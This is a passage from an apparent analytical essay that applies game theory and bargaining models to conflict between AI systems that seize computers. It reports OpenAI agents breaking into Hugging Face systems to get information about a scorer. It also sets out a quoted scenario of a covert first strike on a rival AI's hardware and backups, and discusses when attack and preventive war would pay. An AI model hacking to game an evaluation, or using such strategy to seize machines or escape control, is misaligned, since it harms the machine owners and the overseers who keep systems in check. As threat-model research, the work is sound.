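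Small differences on the index are also uncertain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave that model 166, three points below Epoch's later figure. Which model leads also depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index, but its 164 on software engineering was below the 167 of Anthropic's older Fable 5.1. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split on different tests, where GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

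Gaps between groups of companies have lasted much longer. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. ChinaTalk's article would add about two months to that gap because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Epoch's estimate in October 2025 was three months.

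The table shows the power ratios that the lags would imply if power doubled every nine months, as new computing capacity does. The lags are easier to interpret than the index scores. The scores do not measure power, so dividing 174 by 169 does not show how much stronger one model is.

| Gap | Lag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight and closed models, 2026 | 4 months | 1.36 |
| Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months | 1.71 |
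| The same average, allowing for unreleased models | 9 months | 2.00 |
| Chinese and American models, widest gap | 14 months | 2.94 |

The ratios are well below the hundred-to-one difference between a thousand computers and ten. They are also smaller than Kokotajlo's argument from the history of war would require, since a seven-month lead would equal 30 years of industrial-era progress only if progress were about 50 times faster than it was then.

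They would be too low if growth were faster than exponential. The index offers some evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and Fable 5.2 scored higher than even the faster trend predicted. The arrival of models trained to reason at length, at about the same time, would explain a single speed-up as well as a system that speeds up its own improvement would. Bogaart and colleagues mention AI's growing role in AI research as a possible cause of further acceleration, but point out that Fable 5.2 is only one data point.

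### Systems that seize machines

Score gaps between commercial products are weak evidence about AI systems that take machines from one another. The index measures a model's capability, but not how many copies an owner can run or which machines those copies can reach. Two rival systems running on the same rented model can therefore have the same score even if one controls far more computers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which a single Fable 5.2 agent directed more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to build an operating system.

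The public rankings may also leave out the models best at breaking into computers. OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In tests, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic also requires organisations to apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards.

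Some of the forces that close gaps between AI products would be weaker between AI systems that seize computers. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, works because companies sell access to their models. A system that kept its outputs to itself would give rivals nothing to train on. Falling computer prices would not help a victim catch up if the attacker kept taking its new machines. However, companies and governments have strong reasons to shut down a system that steals their machines, while they tolerate a competitor that sells a better product.

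High scores may also exaggerate what a system could do over a long campaign. Hong gave six models, including the top two on the index, real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on tests predict. Keeping control of thousands of machines for months would be a long and messy real-world task.

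Breaking into a machine may not require the best model. In Epoch's offline experiments, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. The same method failed on Chrome. An AI system several months behind the leader could therefore take over poorly defended machines, possibly including some of the leader's own.

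## Whether a leading system would attack its rivals

A leading AI system that can break into a rival's machines may still leave the rival alone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when an attack would succeed and when it would be worth the risk. In their lag-attack-defence model, the leader prepares an attack while the rival races to prepare a defence. The model is about artificial general intelligences, by which they mean broadly capable systems that plan strategically and seek power.

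### The condition for a sole survivor

The model uses four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from a system's creation until it is pursuing its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag (LT) is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the rival's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
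- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack permanently disempowers a rival unless the rival has a defence in place, in which case the attack always fails. The simplest version has only two systems, and both know which is ahead. The leader attacks and the rival defends, each as soon as it can. Each acts once, without seeing the other's choice, and they cannot bargain.

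If the leader's takeoff starts at time 0, its attack is ready at TT + AT. The rival's takeoff starts at LT, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader becomes the sole survivor if its attack comes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Subtracting TT from both sides leaves:

AT < LT + DT

Takeoff time cancels out because it delays the attack and the defence equally. The attacker still has the advantage because the rival has to make up for its late start. If an attack takes 30 days and the rival starts 20 days behind, the rival has less than 10 days to build its defence.

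Bostrom thought the shape of the takeoff mattered. In his example, a project needs nine months to reach the point where its AI drives its own improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach superintelligence three months before its rival's AI began to drive its own improvement. This difference in ability has no effect in the model, because a completed defence stops an attacker of any strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter if relative strength affected the odds.

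They treat the three remaining times as normally distributed (following a bell curve) and calculate the probability that LT + DT − AT is above zero. The table shows their two cases, with standard deviations in brackets. The times can be read as days.

| Case | LT | AT | DT | LT + DT − AT | Chance of a sole survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 (3.3) | Nearly 1 |
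| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 (4.4) | About 0.003 |

In the first case the leader has 57 days to spare on average, about 17 standard deviations. In the second its attack is 12 days late on average, so it wins only if the times are unusually far from their averages. The second result depends heavily on the small standard deviations. If the standard deviations for lag and attack time were 10 days instead of 3, the leader would have about a 20 percent chance of winning with the same averages.

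Speeding up both attack and defence also helps the leader if the lag stays the same. In another of their examples, the attack takes 100 days, the defence takes 50 and the rival lags by 51, so the attack succeeds by one day. If both became twice as fast, the leader would win with 26 days to spare. If a shortage of computing power made both take 50 percent longer, the attack would fail, because it would take 150 days and the rival would be ready after 126.

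The leader also wins whenever the rival's lag alone is longer than the time an attack takes. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to become administrators on Hugging Face's systems. With those figures, the leader wins easily in the model. But the agents lost that access within two days, and an attack that permanently disabled a rival could take far longer to prepare.

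### When an attack is worth the risk

The second version of the model lets the systems decide whether to act. Each maximises expected utility, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the leader's estimate of the chance that its attack would succeed, either because it would be quick enough or because the rival would not defend. If W is the payoff from winning, F from a failed attack and N from not attacking, the leader attacks when:

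p × W + (1 − p) × F > N

This is the same as p > (N − F)/(W − F). Suppose that winning (W) is worth 100 and not attacking (N) is worth 60. If a failed attack (F) is worth 50, the leader attacks when its chance of success is above 20 percent. If a failed attack is worth 0, the chance must be above 60 percent. If a failed attack would leave the leader no worse off than not attacking, any chance of success is enough.

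Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a successful attack to be worth far more to the leading system than failing or not attacking, and a failed attack to be only somewhat worse than not attacking. For the rival, being permanently disabled is so bad that it should defend itself even if its defence will probably come too late. They conclude that leaders would almost always attack and rivals defend, unless failed attacks carried a substantial penalty.

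Little changes when either system can choose to attack or defend. The rival's attack would be ready at LT + TT + AT and the leader's defence at TT + DT, so the rival beats a defending leader only if AT + LT < DT. Neither case in the table meets this condition. A rival that prepares an attack also has no defence if the leader strikes first.

The leader could defend instead, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence, since both systems survive as adversaries either way. That seems too optimistic about a failed attack, because a leader that had spent its time attacking would have no defence if the rival struck back. Their model leaves out this danger because each system acts only once.

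### Systems that do not know who leads

A system unsure of its position has more reason to be careful, because its attack is less likely to work and a rival that is ahead may attack it first. The next table gives an invented example in which AT is 30 days, DT is 10 days, and the system expects its rival to attack. Being the sole survivor is worth 100, a successful defence 55, and being disabled 0.

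| Lag | What the system knows | Payoff from attacking | Payoff from defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | It is ahead | 100 | 55 |
| 15 days | It has an even chance of being ahead | 50 | 55 |
| 60 days | It is ahead | 100 | 55 |
| 60 days | It has an even chance of being ahead | 50 | 27.5 |

With a lag of 15 days, uncertainty makes defence the better choice, because even the system that is behind can finish its defence in time (after 25 days, against 30 for the attack). With a lag of 60 days, that system's defence would come too late, so a system unsure of its position does better to attack and hope that it is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend keeping AI systems unsure of their position, partly because they think several such systems would be safer for people than one. In this example, uncertainty discourages an attack only when the lag is short.

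### More than two systems

To become the sole survivor, a leader must defeat all its rivals and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had an independent 80 percent chance of defeating each rival, it would defeat all of them 33 percent of the time if there were five and 11 percent of the time if there were ten. The chances would not be independent if the rivals ran the same software, since one flaw might then disable them all. Each additional system is also another possible attacker, which makes defence more valuable because the model assumes that one completed defence protects against all attackers.

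A sole victor therefore becomes less likely as the number of systems grows, but the chance of fighting may not fall. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* conjectures that a single AI with an incentive to seize power could destabilise a whole group, because its first move would force the others to react.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), an experiment in which language models chose between attack and peace over several rounds, offers limited support for this. In the basic version with two agents, 27 of the 52 wars began with simultaneous attacks. With more agents, 51 of 65 did, though part of that increase is expected because a larger group gives more chances for two attacks to coincide. When agents could communicate, only 7 of 34 wars began that way. When the agents knew that a game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended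 in war.

### Rivals as obstacles and the cost of failure

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider only systems that seek power, so they assume a motive for attack from the start. Many AI systems would have no such motive. A system that manages a warehouse gains nothing by disabling one that schedules trains, unless they compete for the same computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get information about the scorer, not to remove a competitor.

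Even systems with conflicting goals might gain more from trade than from fighting if each is better at different tasks. A system that gives little weight to the distant future also has less reason to remove a rival that would get in its way only later. But a leader with modest goals could still attack a rival that might otherwise overtake it and attack first.

If its attack failed, the leader could lose its trade with the rival or start a long war that drains its resources. The more systems there are, the more of them could punish it. For a system that runs on other people's hardware, the greatest risk may be discovery, since owners who noticed the attack could remove the system, as OpenAI and Hugging Face removed the agents. The assumption that failure carries a low penalty is therefore doubtful for any system that people can still switch off.

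### Whether one successful attack is enough

In the model, a successful attack permanently removes the rival. An essay by A. Nobody on the Effective Altruism Forum describes how this might happen. The attacker would secretly map its rival's processors, networks and backups, then strike them all at once, using hacked robots or manipulated people to reach offline copies. People would see only that an advanced AI system had stopped working for no apparent reason.

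The essay's own objections weaken the case. The rival may have hidden copies, and an attacker that cannot find them all might wait until it can. Waiting lengthens AT, which gives the rival more time to defend itself. The essay also concedes that even a more advanced system might be unable to destroy another completely, in which case the first strike would begin a long campaign to suppress the surviving copies.

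OpenAI's experience also shows how easily an organisation can lose track of copies of a model, even on its own computers. In July its staff overlooked a copy of the model, though that copy had not hidden itself to survive an attack.

Two works on competition between states and companies express similar doubts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that a sudden lead could be decisive, but warns that eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive advantage also requires someone to stay in control of the leading systems. If the leader were itself an AI system, staying in control would include preventing its own copies from becoming rivals.

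### How investment changes the balance of offence and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that defence probably takes longer than attack, because studies of cybersecurity mostly find that attackers have the advantage when investment is low. The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the term can also refer to the amount of damage, so writers who disagree about the balance may be measuring different things.

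Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that the balance can reverse as both sides invest more. Suppose that a system has N unknown flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them at random, while defenders find and fix D. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker has found is:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N. The second is the share that the defenders have missed. Applying the formula to a system with ten flaws gives these results:

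| Flaws the defenders fix | Usable flaws for an attacker with equal effort | Usable flaws for an attacker with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides increase their effort from a low level, the attacker gains at first because they are unlikely to find the same flaws. As effort keeps rising, the defenders find nearly all the flaws and the attacker's advantage disappears. The last column, which matters most for unequal AI systems, shows that ten times the effort gives the attacker ten times as many usable flaws at the start, but almost no advantage once defenders have fixed nine of the ten flaws.

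The weaker system does not have to do all this work itself. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in fixing the software as the defender, so a system with ten computers can benefit from fixes that a large company publishes. Their result also favours defence more if attacker and defender tend to find the same flaws, as might happen if both used similar AI models.

The formula assumes that no new flaws appear, but real programs keep changing. Defenders also have to find nearly every flaw, since an attacker may need only one to get in. Some attacks do not follow the pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile attacks to favour the attacker at any scale, because any interceptor may miss. If each interceptor works 80 percent of the time, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty.

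*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of at least one breach is very sensitive to the relative speed of attack and defence. Defenders can also slow an attacker down by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting how fast data leaves a network, or locking accounts after suspicious behaviour. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms. Both make AT longer in the lag-attack-defence model.

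Wars may be short even when attackers have the advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence is much easier. When attack is much easier, war is likely but tends to be quick and small. States do worst between these extremes, where they must arm heavily to deter attacks and the wars that do occur are large. If the same holds for AI systems, lasting conflict is unlikely when a leading system can most easily defeat its rivals.

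### Finding and fixing flaws in 2026

AI has made software flaws easier to find. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find, in six hours, a critical flaw in a WordPress add-on that more than 40,000 websites used.

Defenders have the same tools as attackers. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 271 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* predicted that defenders, who had until then fought attackers to a draw, could now win "decisively". Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed, provided that defenders can write fixes and get them to users quickly.

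They cannot yet do so for much other software. *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck* (Business Standard) reported in May that Anthropic had found more than 23,000 possible flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects, and that developers had fixed 97 of those flaws. Serious flaws took about two weeks each to fix, because people had to confirm the problem, contact the developers, and write and test the repair. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that by September the total had reached 26,153, of which 202, or 0.8 percent, had been fixed. Two months later, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) put the number fixed at 217.

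These counts may understate the number of repairs, since Anthropic went more than three months without updating its public list. Large companies have also moved faster. Anthropic reports that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) anticipated this division, with well-funded firms paying for the best defences and organisations with fewer resources remaining exposed.

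Finding flaws is now much faster than fixing them, which supports the view that DT is longer than AT for most software today. Publishing a fix can even help attackers for a while, as Epoch's experiment with GLM 5.3 showed. But most of the delay in fixing flaws comes from people checking and coordinating repairs. An AI system that could rewrite and test the software on its own machines might avoid much of that delay, so the figures from 2026 are a poor guide to how quickly such a system could defend itself.

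### Negotiation, gradual gains and human intervention

Systems in the model cannot negotiate, although a settlement might leave both better off than an attack would. An attack in the model also either wins completely or fails. A leader could instead take a few machines each month, or disable only its most dangerous rival. Each small step would risk less than an all-out attack, but the early ones would warn the others.

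Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that later versions could make the chance of victory depend on how much computing power each side spends. If the leader spends C1 and the rival C2, the leader's chance could depend on the ratio between them:

C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m)

Or it could depend on the difference:

1/(1 + e^(k(C2 − C1)))

Here m and k set how much an advantage matters. Suppose the leader has 1,260 computers and the rival has 1,000, both numbers double every nine months, and each side commits everything to the fight. With m = 1, the ratio formula gives the leader a 56 percent chance of winning both now and nine months later. With k = 0.005, the difference formula gives it a 79 percent chance now and 93 percent after nine months. Under the difference formula, the leader would therefore do better to wait, even though its relative advantage stays constant.

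The model also leaves out people, who could decline to build power-seeking systems, or detect and disable them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith expects a world with many advanced AI systems to be much better at detecting and containing dangerous ones, partly because people could use other AI systems to help.

Engineers could also fix a system's flaws before releasing it, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a defence head start. If AT is 100, DT is 50 and LT is 51, the leader wins by one day, so engineers who saved the rival even two days of work would change the outcome.

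## Why unequal parties fight when they could settle

The systems in the lag-attack-defence model cannot bargain, so the model does not explain why a leader would attack a rival that was ready to make concessions. Political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) raises the same puzzle about states. Since fighting is wasteful, an explanation must show what keeps states from a deal that both would prefer. It is not enough that no police force stops them from fighting, or that one side has a good chance of winning.

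### Settlements exist however unequal the parties are

Suppose systems A and B dispute a pool of computers worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins the whole pool with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, whoever wins. On average, A gets p − cA from fighting and B gets 1 − p − cB.

Now consider a settlement that gives A a share x and B the rest. A prefers it to fighting if x is more than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x being less than p + cB. Both prefer the settlement if:

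p − cA < x < p + cB

This range is cA + cB wide, whatever the value of p. If A has a 90 percent chance of winning and each side's cost is 0.05, any share for A between 0.85 and 0.95 is better for both than war. If the two are equally strong, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.55. Inequality moves the range in A's favour, perhaps until B keeps almost nothing, but does not eliminate it, so inequality alone does not explain fighting.

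The calculation assumes that the two sides agree about p, that neither enjoys fighting for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize. Some prizes are hard to divide, such as control of the server that issues everyone's passwords. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that even then the two sides have a better option than war. They could draw lots, with a 0.9 chance for A and 0.1 for B. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a war, without the losses from fighting. But the loser could attack anyway, so the obstacle is a commitment problem, in which neither side can guarantee that it will accept the result.

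### When power and possessions do not match

Theorists have long disagreed about whether inequality makes war more or less likely. Some hold that equal power keeps the peace because each side restrains the other, while others hold that a large advantage does because the weak do not dare to resist. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, points out that a weaker party accepts any given demand more readily, which makes war less likely, but its rival also demands more, which makes war more likely.

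In Powell's model, two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory, and either can attack instead. Each knows its own cost of fighting but not the other's. The danger of war depends on the gap between p, one side's chance of winning, and q, the share it already holds. If p and q match, neither side expects to gain enough from fighting to cover its costs. If a state's chance of winning is much larger than its share, it has a reason to attack, and its opponent has to guess how large a concession would satisfy it.

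Powell works out one case in which each side thinks the other's cost of fighting is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. If the gap between p and q is D, the chance of war is D − D² for D up to 0.5, and 25 percent for any larger gap.

| A's chance of winning | A's share now | Gap | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 24% |
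| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 24% |

The percentages depend on the assumed costs, but the risk is always zero at a perfect match. Powell suggests that statistical studies of power and war may have reached conflicting results partly because they left out what each side already held.

A system with a thousand computers and a rival with ten could remain at peace as long as a fight would leave them with roughly those shares. If an update gave the smaller system an even chance of winning, a fight would become more likely even though the two systems would be more equal in power. A gap between what an AI system has and what it could take by force could open quickly, because contracts and access rights determine which machines it may use, while a new model can change overnight what it could take.

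### Hidden strength

In Powell's 1996 model, the better-off side always concedes just enough to prevent an attack when there is full information. War happens in the model only because each side has private information, the first of Fearon's two main explanations for war.

Suppose A does not know whether B has hidden backup copies. A would win a fight with probability 0.9 if B has none and 0.6 if it has some, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. B would then accept a share of 0.05 if it has no backups, but would insist on 0.35 if it has them. A can offer 0.35 and be sure of keeping 0.65, or it can offer 0.05, which leaves it with 0.95 if B accepts and 0.55 on average if B fights. If A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B has no backups, the low offer is worth 0.87 on average, so A makes it and accepts a 20 percent risk of war.

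B could avoid this war by proving that it has backups. Saying so would not help, since a system without backups would make the same claim to get a better deal. Showing A where they are would be convincing, but A would then know what to destroy. Fearon's explanation requires both private information and a reason to misrepresent or hide it.

Private information is a weaker explanation for wars that go on for years, because fighting reveals how strong each side is. Powell cites Fearon's finding that the two sides in a civil war usually understand each other well after a few years. Learning more can even make war more likely. Britain went to war in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to grant his demands.

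### Promises that a rising rival would break

Fearon's second explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when neither side has private information. Suppose A and B share a pool of computers over two periods, and using the pool is worth 1 in each period. They can fight in either period, and the winner takes the whole pool from then on. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Both sides value the second period as much as the first. A's chance of winning is p in the first period and p' in the second.

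If A fights now, it gets 2p − 0.1 on average. If it settles, the most that B can give it in the first period is the whole pool, worth 1. In the second period B makes the offer, and it offers only what A could get by fighting then, which is p' − 0.1. So A fights now if:

2p − 0.1 > 1 + (p' − 0.1)

The cost of fighting appears on both sides and cancels out.

| A's chance now | A's chance later | Payoff from fighting now | Most that A can get by settling | Result |
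|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | Peace |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | War |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |

An advantage of 0.9 leads to peace if it is constant, but to war if A expects to lose it. Political scientists call the second case preventive war, in which a declining party attacks a rising one before losing its advantage.

Both sides would prefer a deal to war. If A's chance of winning is going to fall from 0.9 in the first period to 0.1 in the second, B could give A the whole pool, worth 1, in the first period and promise it 0.7 in the second. A would then get 1.7, the same as it expects from fighting now, and B would get 0.3 instead of the 0.1 it expects from war. But in the second period A could expect nothing from fighting, so B could break its promise and keep the whole pool, gaining 0.7. A knows this in advance, so it has reason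 to fight now.

The result depends partly on who has more bargaining power in the second period. If A made the offer in that period, it could keep what both sides save by not fighting and get p' + 0.1. In that case, a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 would no longer cause war, but a fall to 0.1 still would.

Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the value that peace would save. If the dispute has no fixed end, both sides are patient and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, a single shift of size s causes war when:

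s × (1 − d) > d

If fighting destroys 10 percent of what is in dispute, a shift in power of just over 11 percentage points is enough to motivate preventive war. If it destroys 30 percent, the shift must exceed 43 points. More destructive weapons can therefore make preventive war less likely.

Powell finds the same mechanism in surprise attacks. A party that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the opponent. Suppose A wins 80 percent of the time if it strikes first but only 68 percent if B does, and fighting destroys 10 percent of the prize. A will not accept less than 72 percent of the prize, and B will not let A have more than about 71 percent, so no division satisfies both, even though the underlying balance of power is steady. Two AI systems that could each revoke the other's access in seconds might be in this position.

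### The cost of staying on guard

A steady inequality can also lead to war if keeping the peace takes a lot of resources. In another of Powell's models, each side has to spend resources in every period to deter an attack. If both are very patient, at least one prefers war when war would destroy a smaller share of resources than they spend on guarding against each other. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war.

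A leading AI system with a thousand computers might face a similar choice even against a rival with ten. The leader has to guard every machine, because the rival needs to find only one flaw. If this guarding took 12 percent of the two systems' combined computing power and a war would permanently destroy 10 percent, one side would do better to fight. But victory would free that computing power only if the leader no longer needed to guard its machines. A leader that had other rivals, or that could not be sure it had found every copy of the defeated one, would have to continue most of the guarding.

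### A rival that gains machines week by week

Powell's rule is about large, rapid shifts, but small ones can add up. Suppose a leader and its rival dispute a pool of computers whose use is worth 1 a week for 100 weeks. The winner of a fight keeps the pool for the remaining weeks, and each side loses 5 by fighting. The leader starts with a 90 percent chance of winning. The rival acquires machines elsewhere, so the leader's chance falls by one percentage point a week for 80 weeks.

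The leader gets 0.9 × 100 − 5, or 85, if it fights at once. The rival would do best to fight in week 45, when it would have a 55 percent chance of winning the remaining 55 weeks. Fighting then would be worth about 25 to it, so any lasting peace must give it at least that much. That leaves the leader at most 75, so it does better by attacking immediately. A single drop in the leader's chance would cause war only if it exceeded about 10 points, but a slide of one point a week also causes war because neither side can stop it.

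A slower decline need not cause war. If the leader lost only half a point a week, the rival's best opportunity would come in week 40 and be worth 13. The leader could get up to 87 by settling, which is more than it would get by fighting.

The source of the rival's machines also matters. The two sides bargain over machines that they could also use to fight, so a leader that hands some over strengthens its rival for the next round of talks. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which such concessions still do not lead to war. The rising side asks for a little at a time, and each concession leaves the other side slightly better off than a war would. Peace holds because power changes only as fast as the two sides agree to make transfers. A rival that rents or steals its machines from others grows at a pace the leader has not agreed to.

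Fearon's result also requires that small concessions produce small changes in power. Handing over one more processor would probably meet this condition, but handing over the password server would not, because it could give the rival control of everything else at once.

### Bargaining over power itself

A rival whose growth alarms the leader could offer to grow less. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that in a two-period model, war never happens if the parties can negotiate over their future strength as well as the prize, however large the coming shift in power would have been. In the earlier example with A at 0.9, the rival would have to limit its chance of winning in the second period to 20 percent. A would then get at least 1.7 from settling, as much as from war. The deal would not depend on the rival keeping a promise about how to use its strength, because the rival would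 be too weak to break the deal.

States have made such bargains. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets, and the United States agreed to scrap 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux thinks many more cases leave no record, because states that expect a hostile reaction never start the build-up.

Chadefaux also describes conditions under which this solution fails, and several of them could apply to AI systems:

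- **Strength that nobody can hand over:** A rival can return computers, but it cannot return what it has learned about breaking into them. It could delete a trained model, though the leader would have to trust that no copy remained.
- **Third parties:** A system that gives up machines to reassure the leader also becomes weaker against everyone else. The more rivals it has, the more each concession costs.
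- **Unequal patience:** When the prize is itself a source of power, a rising party that cares mainly about the present may refuse to give up enough today to satisfy a declining party that cares about the future.

A limit on computing power is probably the easiest concession for AI systems to make, since machines are countable and a system can give them up one at a time. A rival's limit would be less reassuring if the rival were improving mainly through better software.

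### Build-ups that others can see

Economic growth rarely shifts power quickly enough to cause a preventive war. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts come from decisions to build up military strength, which gives opponents a chance to prevent them. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Kocher) explains that a new weapon takes years to build, and a stronger opponent can attack before it is finished. If everyone can see such investments, the threat of attack deters states from starting them, and no preventive war happens.

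War becomes possible when a state can hide what it is doing. It may be tempted to build weapons in secret and reveal them only once they are finished. Its opponents know this and may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro interpret the 2003 invasion of Iraq this way, because the American government believed Iraq had a weapons programme that did not exist.

This deterrence works only if the leader can see a rival's growth and has time to respond, and neither may be true when a system gains machines week by week. A large data centre is hard to hide and takes a long time to build. But a system with enough money can rent a thousand computers within minutes and use them immediately, and stolen computers are even harder to count. OpenAI took days to discover what its own agents had seized on its own network, and a rival would know less. A leader that could not tell whether a system had ten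 computers or a thousand might attack it when it still had ten.

Other models suggest that preventive war is rarer than these arguments imply. *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that the standard models predict too many wars because they assume that states know how power will shift, when states have to estimate it. *Hedging for Better Bets* considers a declining state that does not know whether a rising one is hostile. The declining state can apply limited containment and see whether the rising one keeps cooperating, which can reveal enough to prevent war even when the shift in power is large. A leading AI system could similarly restrict a rival's access to shared machines for a while. That would help little if the leading system already knew that their goals were incompatible, the one case where the model still predicts preventive war.

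### How AI development could make settlements harder

Simon Goldstein, who helped develop the lag-attack-defence model, applies the bargaining theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* The paper is about war between AI systems and humans, so each of its arguments needs checking before it is applied to war between two AI systems.

Goldstein expects power to shift from humans toward AI for three reasons. More data and computing power improve AI models in a fairly predictable way, and developers have a financial incentive to keep adding both. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. AI systems may also help to improve AI systems. Humans do not improve nearly as fast.

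If two AI systems grow at the same rate, their relative power doesn't change and neither has a reason for preventive war. Sudden new abilities are more dangerous, because one system could gain them months before the other and a sudden jump leaves no time for gradual concessions. Faster-than-exponential growth would widen the leader's advantage. The weaker system would then be the one losing power, and in a long dispute it might fight too. If fighting destroys 10 percent of the prize, a system whose chance of winning is about to fall from 0.4 to 0.1 does better by attacking now than by waiting.

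AI systems might also negotiate over their own growth. Goldstein gives the example of an AI's right to improve itself, where any compromise that allows some improvement also allows some shift in power. Two AI systems could agree to improve at the same rate, an option humans do not have.

Goldstein also expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win. Test scores do not translate into a chance of victory, there are no earlier wars to learn from, and nobody can read a system's plans from its internal workings. The lack of earlier wars would also affect two AI systems. But if they were built on the same model, each could learn a good deal about its rival by testing a copy of itself. They might also interpret evidence in similar ways, which Goldstein recommends for humans and AI systems as a way to reduce disagreement.

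Goldstein uses a game to explain how a war can stay limited. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does best by fighting the same kind of war as its opponent. To settle on restraint, enemies often rely on obvious boundaries that matter to both, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Humans and AI systems may have few of these in common. Two AI systems would have more, and could both leave stored backups alone, though that limit would mean less to a system too small to have backups.

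Goldstein sets aside cases in which one side is vastly stronger, and compares them to people stepping on anthills. Such cases leave almost no bargaining range. If A is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it has no reason to make even a small concession. B could still surrender, but A might not ask it to. If A had a thousand computers and B had ten, they could be close to this case.

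### Whether AI systems could bind themselves

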